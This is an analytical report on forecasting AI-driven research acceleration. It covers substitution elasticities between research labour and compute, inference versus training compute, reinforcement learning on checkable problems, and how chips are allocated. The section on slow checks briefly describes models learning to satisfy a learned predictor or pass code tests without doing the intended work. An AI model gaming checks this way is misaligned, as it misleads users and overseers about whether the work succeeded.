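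The number of AI researchers could grow much faster. The table shows the gain from a hundredfold rise in research labour if compute has a weight of two-thirds, and how long experiment compute, growing 3.3-fold a year, would take to produce the same gain.

| σ between labour and experiment compute | Research effort | Equivalent growth in experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 4 months |
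| 1 | 4.6 times | 15 months |
| 2 | 16 times | 28 months |

If compute grew at half that rate, each gain would be worth twice as many months. At σ = 2, abundant AI labour could therefore make up for several years of slow growth in experiment compute, but at σ = 0.5 it would make up for well under a year. If σ and r were both above 1, algorithmic progress could keep accelerating even if no new power stations opened. But about half of the horizon's growth in this model comes directly from larger training runs, which would still be held back by the supply of electricity.

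## Shifting progress onto inference compute and synthetic data

A company that cannot get enough chips or power for a larger training run can still make progress by letting its existing model reason for longer before answering, or by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check instead of on more human writing. Both methods use inference compute, so the company still needs chips but divides them differently.

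### Longer reasoning in place of larger training runs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, so it can try one approach, find a mistake and try another. Each token takes compute, and writing ten times as many takes at least ten times the compute. A company can also run several copies of a model at once. At its highest setting, GPT-5.6 Sol coordinates four agents by default, which raised its score on a test of command-line work from 88.8 to 91.9 per cent, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026).

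Longer reasoning can help much more than that when a model starts from a low score. Ord writes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that a hundredfold increase in inference compute commonly raises scores on reasoning tests from about 20 to 80 per cent. For comparison with training, he cites two older estimates that using 1,000 times the inference compute helps about as much as using 100 times the training compute. GPT-4 used roughly 100 times the training compute of GPT-3.

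This exchange rate is uncertain, partly because the research behind it is several years old. If the rate held at every scale, σ between training and inference compute would be exactly 1, because a given percentage change in one would always offset a fixed percentage change in the other.

Whether replacing training compute with inference compute saves compute overall depends on how much a company uses the model. Suppose training costs $100 million, and the company wants an improvement that takes either 100 times the training compute or 1,000 times the inference compute. For a research project that would otherwise use $1 million of inference, longer reasoning brings the total to $1.1 billion, compared with $10 billion for the larger training run. For a product that would otherwise use $100 million of inference, longer reasoning costs $100 billion, about ten times as much as the larger training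 run. The two options cost the same at about $10 million of inference. Longer reasoning is therefore a good substitute for more training when a company applies the model to a few valuable problems, but a poor one when it wants to run hundreds of thousands of AI researchers all year.

### Where more reasoning stops helping

The point at which more inference compute stops helping varies widely by task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested six models with larger inference budgets than usual. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, all six stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. On command-line work and hacking exercises, they were still improving at the largest budgets tested. OpenAI also saw gains from longer runs when it asked GPT-5.6 Sol to turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The model succeeded on 24.9 per cent of tasks within two hours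 and 33.7 per cent within six.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord looked at where returns flatten in METR's data on time horizons. He divided the cost of each AI attempt by the time a person would need for the same task. GPT-5 cost about $13 per human hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, which is as much as a human software engineer costs. A task 2.7 times as long therefore cost about 25 times as much. Ord treated a model as saturated when 10 per cent more spending lengthened the tasks it could do by only 1 per cent. At that rate, doubling the length would take about 1,000 times the money.

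The dollar figures for OpenAI's models may be several times too high, because METR estimated their prices from an older model. The curve would still flatten at the correct prices, since an error in the price per token shifts the whole curve without changing its shape.

A model cannot do some tasks however long it reasons. Better training can make those tasks possible, but the new model often needs many steps to do them. In these cases, longer reasoning and better training are complements.

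### Ord and Epoch AI on the cost

Ord concludes that the rising cost of reasoning will hold AI back. A company pays for a training run once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. He also finds moderate evidence that the cost of having frontier models do an hour's worth of human work is rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend increasingly describes work that AI can do but nobody would pay for.

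Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) that the burden may not last, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, an OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 per cent of a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, a newer one needed 5 million. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

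Developers bring the cost down by training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, teaching models to reason more briefly, and running them more efficiently on better chips. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 2026) reported that the company's mid-sized model matched GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price. Epoch AI warns that the cost may be falling more slowly than it appears, because small models that imitate large ones do better on benchmarks than on other work.

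These positions are partly compatible, since Ord considers the best model on the day of its release and Epoch AI considers the same ability a year or two later. If a new ability takes 100 times as much inference compute as people are willing to pay for, at Epoch AI's rates it becomes affordable after two to three years. That wait is short for most customers but long for a company whose research would speed up as soon as it could use the ability widely. If the company's stock of chips is fixed, it also doesn't benefit from the part of the decline in cost that comes from better chips.

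Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes that costs are rising at the frontier. It compared successive leading models on tasks at their time horizons and found that the cost of AI relative to human labour had not increased. With spending capped at one thirty-second of the human cost, the horizon doubled about every three months. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains the difference from Ord's result. It argues that an eight-hour task should cost more than a one-hour task, for AI as for people, and that only a rise relative to the human cost means that progress is coming from higher spending on inference.

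Ord had wanted a larger set of models and a comparison by release date. Redwood Research's result is closer to that, so the recent growth in time horizons is probably due less to heavy spending than he feared. This also means that longer reasoning has replaced less training compute than the headline results for reasoning models suggest.

### Training on problems that a program can check

Models learn to use long reasoning mainly through reinforcement learning. A developer gives the model a mathematics problem with a known answer, and the model writes, say, 16 solutions. A program checks the answers. If four are correct, training makes the reasoning in those four more likely and the reasoning in the other twelve less likely. Nobody has to write a worked solution. The problems must be hard enough to teach the model something but not so hard that every attempt fails, because then it has no correct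 solution to learn from.

For code, the program runs tests instead of comparing answers. The successful attempts are also synthetic data (training data written by an AI system), which developers can use to train other models.

The clearest published evidence comes from mathematics, where OpenAI's charts for its early reasoning models o1 and o3 show accuracy on a competition for school students rising from about 26 to 88 per cent as reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold. In coding, GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score on a test of real software problems. Ord thinks this fits a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but OpenAI also changed other things about the model.

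Ord estimates that a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute gives about the same gain as 100 times the inference compute. A model learns slowly from reinforcement learning because it may generate thousands of tokens before it gets any feedback on whether its answer was right, while training on human text gives feedback on every token. Developers could manage a 10,000-fold increase only because they started from almost nothing. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as the rest of training, as it reportedly did for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase in it multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

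Epoch AI doubts that the returns to reinforcement learning are this poor. Ord read them off charts from which OpenAI had removed the scale. A later method improved more than twice as fast with compute as a common earlier one, though in much smaller experiments. Developers also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a tiny part of their costs.

Synthetic data takes compute to make. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference that serves users from inference that is part of training inside a company. A developer that runs out of human text and turns to reinforcement learning needs more inference for training, so it replaces a shortage of data with a greater need for chips.

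### Slow and costly checks

The method works best when checking is fast, cheap and reliable. Suppose a model trains for 500 rounds and makes 2,000 attempts in each, or one million in total. If each check takes a minute and costs a tenth of a cent, and the checks in a round run at the same time, they add about eight hours of waiting and cost $1,000 in total. If each attempt is a molecule design that takes a laboratory a week and $1,000 to test, the checks take almost ten years and cost $1 billion, even if the laboratory can test all 2,000 designs in a round at once.

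Developers can train a second model to predict the laboratory's results, but the first model then learns to produce outputs that the second model predicts will succeed, including some that would fail in the laboratory. Code tests have a milder version of this problem, because a program can pass every test and still not do what its user wanted.

Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be one of the easier fields because agents can quickly test whether a change helps, while fields such as biology may have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback. Quick testing is possible for changes that make code run faster, but less so for new model designs, which may need testing at full scale. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, with progress fast in software and mathematics and much slower in messier work.

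### When human text runs short

Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Their source is a projection that Villalobos and colleagues published in June 2024, three months before OpenAI announced its first reasoning model. The projection applies to the older way of training, in which a larger model needs more human text.

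When training compute grows fourfold a year, the amount of text needed under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule doubles each year. Doubling the supply of text would therefore postpone the shortage by only about one year.

How much a shortage of text would matter depends on what replaces it. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. They think developers can gain only once from better filtering of internet text, but that the supply of data for later stages of training could grow more easily, because AI systems could help design new problems and the programs that check them. That seems likely for mathematics and code, but AI-designed problems would help much less with knowledge that people have never written down and no program can check.

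### Dividing fixed chips between AI researchers and experiments

Since longer reasoning, synthetic data and AI researchers all need inference compute, a company has to decide how much to take away from experiments. Suppose AI systems supply all its research labour and its stock of chips is fixed. It uses K for experiments and K_inf to run AI researchers, whose labour is A × K_inf, where A is how efficiently they run. A chip costs the same in either use, so the division is best when one more chip would add as much to research effort in one use as in the other. With the CES formula, this means

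γK^(ρ−1) = (1 − γ)A^ρ × K_inf^(ρ−1)

K_inf/K = [(1 − γ)/γ]^σ × A^(σ−1)

The exponent σ − 1 combines two effects. When AI researchers run more efficiently, each chip produces more labour, which is a reason to give them more chips. But the company also needs fewer chips for the labour it already uses, and can move the freed chips to experiments. If labour and experiments are complements, the second effect is stronger, so the best ratio of chips running AI researchers to chips running experiments falls as AI improves.

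In the table, a company has 1,000 chips and starts with 500 in each use. AI researchers then become 100 times as efficient.

| σ | Chips for AI researchers | Chips for experiments | Research effort with the old division | With the best division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91 | 909 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 990 | 10 | 30.3 | 50.5 |

At σ = 0.5, moving chips to experiments raises the ceiling on research effort from 2 to 4 but doesn't remove it, because almost all 1,000 chips can eventually run experiments. If better software reduced the compute needed for experiments as fast as the compute needed for AI researchers, the best division of chips between them would not change, whatever the value of σ.

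Companies can move chips between some uses within days. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). However, these chips moved between models, not between running AI researchers and running experiments.

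### OpenAI's hundredfold increase

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The formula does not directly apply to this period because it assumes that AI can already do all the research labour, which was not true in early 2026. If it did apply and nothing else had changed, it would imply a σ above 1, since the ratio rose while AI was improving. The explanation that follows is the author's inference, not OpenAI's.

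Suppose each experiment needs 1,000 chip-hours and exactly 100 hours of research work, so σ between labour and experiments is zero. An hour of AI work takes one chip-hour. At first AI can do only 12 minutes of the 100 hours, and people do the rest. Later it can do 20 hours.

| Stage | Work AI does per experiment | Chip-hours for AI researchers | Their share of all chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few tasks automated | 0.2 hours | 0.2 | 0.02% |
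| More tasks automated | 20 hours | 20 | 2% |
| AI then becomes 10 times as efficient | 20 hours | 2 | 0.2% |

The share rises about 100-fold even though more labour cannot replace any experiments. It falls again once AI becomes more efficient without taking over new tasks.

A similar rise occurs without new tasks when AI becomes efficient enough to be worth adding to a human staff. Suppose σ = 0.5, the weights are equal, and a company can use its chips to run AI researchers. If all the chips together could supply 1.01 times as much labour as the staff, the company should use only 0.25 per cent of them for this. If they could supply six times as much, the best share is 17 per cent, almost 70 times higher, but at 100 times as much it falls to 8 per cent. The first large rise in AI use therefore looks much the same whether σ is high or low.

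OpenAI's later figures fit the first explanation. In January its researchers used agents mostly to write research and infrastructure code. By August they used agents more in every category of work, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring training runs, though high-level planning was still a minimal part of that use. Agents also succeeded more often at the tasks researchers gave them. But their use for coding had also grown, so part of the increase may have come from researchers using AI more for tasks it could already do.

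The share grew 100-fold, so it cannot have started above 1 per cent. OpenAI has not published the current share, which could be anywhere from a fraction of a per cent to most of its research compute. Cunningham and colleagues think inference is probably still a small part of research spending. Other measures grew less. OpenAI's internal agent token use rose about 22-fold over the same six months, and OpenAI reports that median use of its coding tool in the research department rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher's agents used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices.

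OpenAI cautions that such figures do not measure research progress, and says compute may limit progress more as other bottlenecks shrink. Among researchers running experiments, the number of experiments per person reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot. The company could learn something about σ by looking only at the tasks that its agents already did reliably in January, and checking whether those tasks' share of compute, relative to experiments, rose or fell as the agents became more efficient.

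## Comparing the cases: which elasticity each one measures

Published values of σ for AI research run from −0.10 to 2.58, but they describe different pairs of inputs, and several come from outside AI. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, estimated how easily American factories can replace workers with machines, and Epoch AI applied their result to AI research. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which model AI's effect on the whole economy, use similar values.

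| Source | Inputs | What stays fixed | Period | σ | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oberfield and Raval | Labour and capital in factories | National technology | 1972–2007 | 0.5 to 0.7 | Estimated |
| Erdil and Barnett | Research labour and experiment compute | Chips | Future | 0.7 | Borrowed from factories |
| Davidson's 2025 reply for Forethought | Research labour and experiment compute | Chips | Future | 0.83 to 1 | Judgement |
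| Whitfill and Wu, first version | Research labour and raw compute | Compute's weight in research | 2014–2024 | 2.58 | Estimated |
| Whitfill and Wu, second version | Research labour and frontier-scale experiments | Number of experiments, by assumption | 2014–2024 | −0.10 | Estimated |
| Ho and Whitfill | Research labour and compute | Compute | Future | 1 | Assumed |
| Kwa | Coding and researchers' other work | Total working time | 2024–2026 | At least 0.5 | Inferred from code output |
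| Demirer and colleagues | Code and later steps such as review | Human effort at later steps | After developers adopt AI tools | 0.25 | Fitted to data |
| Jones and Tonetti | Tasks across the economy | List of tasks | 1950–2023 and future | 0.3 | Chosen from capital-labour studies |
| *Takeoff speeds report* | Tasks across the economy | List of tasks | Future | 0.67 | Borrowed |
| *GATE* | Tasks across the economy | List of tasks | Future | 0.61 | Borrowed |
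| Tadepalli | AI research tasks | Chips and staff | Long run | 0.61 | Borrowed from *GATE* |
| Ord | Training and inference compute | Model performance | Older models | About 1 | Implied by an exchange rate |

Only Whitfill and Wu estimated σ between research labour and compute from data on AI companies, and much of that data comes from outside estimates. They got two values for σ, one above 1 and one below.

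### How factories replace workers with machines

Oberfield and Raval used a census that covers more than 180,000 American factories every five years. They compared factories in the same industry across areas with different wages. They assumed that capital costs the same everywhere, so a factory in a high-wage area has more reason to replace workers with machines. If wages are 10 per cent higher in one area and its factories use about 4 per cent more capital per worker, σ is about 0.4.

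High wages may also reflect skilled workers or better technology, which could directly affect a factory's choice of machines. Oberfield and Raval therefore adjusted wages for education and experience. As a further check, they used only the wage differences that they could predict from other features of an area, such as its climate. People accept lower pay where the weather is pleasant, but weather otherwise has little effect on how a factory combines workers and machines. These estimates stayed between about 0.3 and 0.6.

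For a single factory, their main estimates of σ were 0.3 to 0.5, but for manufacturing as a whole they found 0.5 to 0.7. Customers account for the difference. When wages rise, costs rise most at factories that employ many people, and buyers switch to goods from factories that rely more on machines. The whole sector then uses more capital per worker, even if no factory changes its methods. In the simplest version of their model,

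σ_sector = (1 − χ) × σ_factory + χ × ε

Here χ (chi) measures how much factories differ in their reliance on machines. It is 0 if they are all alike and 1 if some use only machines and the others only workers. ε (epsilon) measures how strongly production shifts away from a factory whose costs rise. For the average industry in 1987, χ was about 0.1, σ within a factory was 0.43 and ε was 2.9, which gives an industry-level elasticity of 0.68. Shifts between industries raised the figure for all manufacturing to 0.72, and by 2007 that figure had fallen to 0.54.

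Epoch AI's 0.7 comes from Oberfield and Raval's (2014) working paper, which found that the elasticity had been stable at about 0.7 since 1970. The later estimates would have strengthened Epoch AI's argument. With equal weights, unlimited labour could multiply research effort by at most 5 at σ = 0.7 and by at most 2.3 at σ = 0.54.

### Where the task elasticities come from

In his 2023 report, Davidson calculated that unlimited cognitive labour would raise GDP only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed the same. The CES formula gives the same result for σ = 0.67 and equal weights. In the basic version of his model, physical capital performs half the tasks in the economy, 30 per cent of those in hardware research and none in software research. His 0.67 therefore does not measure how well AI researchers could manage without experiments, which was the subject of his 2025 dispute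 with Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's *GATE* simulates how investment in AI leads to automation, and how the resulting growth pays for more investment. Users can change σ and choose whether workers whom AI replaces move to the remaining tasks or leave the workforce for good. With 90 per cent of tasks automated and σ at 0.61, output can rise at most about 370-fold if the workers move, and about 37-fold if they leave.

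According to Tadepalli, the values in both models draw on estimates of substitution between capital and labour in whole sectors or economies, as does the 0.5 that Korinek and Suh use in a similar model. He took his own 0.61 from *GATE* and notes that nobody has estimated σ between AI research tasks. The agreement among 0.5, 0.61 and 0.67 is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements would be.

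*GATE*'s range for σ, 0.17 to 0.83, gives a better idea of the uncertainty. If 90 per cent of tasks are automated and workers can move freely to the remaining tasks, output can rise to at most 16 times its starting level at the low end of the range and about 760,000 times at the high end.

### Four different quantities

If a company had many more researchers but the same number of chips, the speedup in its research would depend on σ between labour and compute. If AI took over the coding while people still had to choose the experiments, the speedup would depend on σ between tasks.

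The gain from hiring one more researcher depends mainly on labour's current share of costs. If that share is one-third, as Ho and Whitfill guess, 1 per cent more staff raises research effort by a third of 1 per cent. Whether a company can get more chips depends on how much chipmakers increase production when prices rise. If AI companies' combined budget doubled and chip output rose by only 10 per cent, it would have risen about 0.16 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in price.

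Confusing labour-compute substitution with task substitution can double a forecast. Suppose σ is 0.71 and each input has a share of one-half. With a fixed stock of experiment compute and unlimited labour, research effort can reach 5.7 times its starting level. If AI systems supply unlimited labour for half the tasks and a fixed staff does the other half, research effort can reach 11.3 times its starting level. The second figure is twice as large because the staff used to spend half their time on the tasks that are now automated, and can move that time to the rest. The first case has no such gain because all the chips were already running experiments.

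The larger ceiling applies whenever the scarce input, whether people or chips, can move to the remaining work. If half the company's chips start out running AI researchers, the company can eventually give nearly all its chips to experiments, and the ceiling with fixed compute also rises to 11.3. If the replaced programmers cannot do the remaining work, the ceiling with fixed staff falls to 5.7. The gap grows with automation. When the scarce input's share is one-tenth, the ceiling is about 320 if the input cannot move and 3,200 if it can.

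Tadepalli sets the bottom of his range for σ between research tasks at zero, partly because Whitfill and Wu found a σ of about zero between labour and frontier-scale experiments. In his model, chips are used only to run AI researchers, not experiments, so he acknowledges that their estimates are only indirect evidence. Zero is in any case the lowest value σ can have.

Erdil and Barnett also switched between the two elasticities when they argued that experiments limit research. One of their examples, the automation of programming, is mainly evidence about σ between research tasks.

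Mistaking the gain from one more researcher for σ would cause an even larger error. If labour's cost share is one-third and σ is 1, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort 4.6-fold. Someone who took the one-third to be σ would calculate that even unlimited labour raises research effort by only 22 per cent.

A shortage of chips is not evidence that labour and compute are complements. Even if σ were 2, which would make them substitutes, AI companies might want far more chips than factories could make. They would lose less from the shortage than if the two were complements, because they could more easily use labour instead.

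### What counts as more of an input

Changing the unit doesn't change σ if the conversion rate is constant. If every experiment always used 100 chips, a company could count either chips or experiments and get the same σ. But frontier-scale experiments have grown along with the models, which is why Whitfill and Wu found strong substitutes in one version and near-perfect complements in the other.

They published both results and list among their limitations that they treated all labour as equally good. Suppose compute per employee rises 400-fold while wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, which implies a σ of 2.6. If each employee also becomes twice as productive, compute per unit of work rises only 200-fold and the relative price of that work only fivefold, which implies a σ of 3.3. Oberfield and Raval partly avoided this problem by measuring labour by what each factory paid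 its workers instead of how many it employed, since better workers usually earn more.

Davidson's 2025 reply has a similar problem. He argued that ρ should be higher in AI research than in manufacturing because AI researchers could become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. But cleverness can increase the effective inputs without changing ρ. If a cleverer researcher is worth several ordinary ones, cleverness counts as more labour, and the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 with equal weights remains 5.7. If cleverer researchers also learn five times as much from each chip, compute has in effect grown fivefold, and the ceiling rises to 28 at the same ρ.

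But a forecaster who counts only chips can get a similar ceiling, 32, by raising ρ to −0.2. When Davidson discussed experiments that need less compute, he also wrote that one could leave ρ unchanged and count experiments instead of compute. His argument is therefore better evidence for a high ceiling than for a high ρ.

### Short run and long run

A factory whose wages rise may need several years to install machines that require fewer workers. Oberfield and Raval followed individual factories over time and estimated σ to be 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 once factories had fully adjusted. The short-run estimate has a standard error of 0.09, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

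Davidson objected to using economists' estimates for AI research partly because most of them cover short periods. That objection does not apply to the estimate of 0.7 that Erdil and Barnett used, which comes from Oberfield and Raval's comparison of areas with long-standing wage differences. The correlation between areas' wages in 1990 and 2000 was 0.93, so factories had had years to adapt.

Davidson's objection still has some force, because comparing areas misses inventions that spread everywhere. If high wages lead engineers to design a machine that needs fewer workers, factories in low-wage areas can buy it too. The difference between areas then understates how much the whole country has changed its methods. Oberfield and Raval show that, if σ is below 1 before such inventions, its long-run value lies between that level and 1. Jones's hypothesis that σ eventually reaches 1 is at the top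 of that range. Even if σ rises only to slightly below 1, the forecast could change greatly, because the ceiling with equal weights is 5 at σ = 0.7 and 512 at σ = 0.9.

How much this adjustment matters depends on how long it takes. Davidson expects fast AI researchers to reorganise their work within days or weeks. They could rewrite code and plans faster than a factory can replace its machines. But they would also have to test whether their new methods work, and some of those tests would take as long as any other experiment. If an acceleration lasted only a few months, research might be closer to its short-run σ for much of that time.

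Demirer and colleagues' elasticity of 0.25 is a short-run value because they hold human effort at later steps fixed. That suited their purpose, but it would be too low for forecasting a company that had retrained its programmers as reviewers.

A long-run value can also be too high. Jones and Tonetti model automation separately, so they chose a σ between tasks below most capital-labour estimates, which already include automation's effect. Tadepalli also models automation separately, but his 0.61 comes from the same kind of study, so he may count some of that effect twice. This probably has little effect on his main result, since his central estimates meet the capability condition even at σ = 0.

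### From small changes to a thousandfold increase

Oberfield and Raval estimated how manufacturing responds to a small change in wages. They did not assume that the whole sector follows a CES formula, so their estimate of 0.7 is not enough on its own to predict the effect of a thousandfold increase in labour. Erdil and Barnett applied it to a change of that kind, but they offered it as one example, called their evidence low-quality and had no better estimate to use.

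Whitfill and Wu's data cover a larger change, but it is towards more compute per employee rather than more labour per chip. Ho and Whitfill also extrapolate when they apply today's cost shares to a company with abundant AI labour, though they proposed experiments to improve on the result. Forethought's range for ρ doesn't extrapolate from small changes, but only because Davidson started from his own guess about research with unlimited labour.

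An elasticity can change a lot between small and large increases, even when the elasticity within each part of the work is constant. Houthakker showed in 1955 that factories that can't substitute one input for another can add up to an economy with a σ of exactly 1. The formula for factories shows how something similar could happen in AI research.

Suppose a company spends equal amounts on two kinds of research. Compute makes up 90 per cent of the cost of designing new models, and 10 per cent of the cost of improving the programs around them. Within each kind, σ between labour and compute is 0.4. Progress of one kind can fairly easily replace progress of the other, with ε at 2. Then χ is 0.64, and for the company as a whole

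σ = 0.36 × 0.4 + 0.64 × 2 ≈ 1.4

A trial with slightly more labour would show that labour and compute are substitutes. But even with unlimited labour and the best division of the chips, research effort could never exceed 12 times its starting level, whereas if σ stayed at 1.4, a thousandfold increase in labour would raise it almost 150-fold. The company can keep moving work towards the programs, but these also need some compute, and within each kind of research σ is still 0.4.

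This partly supports Davidson's argument that developers need only one successful route to better AI. If the company did only one kind of research, with σ at 0.4 and equal weights, its ceiling would be 1.6 instead of 12. But a second route removes the ceiling only if that route needs no scarce compute, or if σ within it is at least 1.
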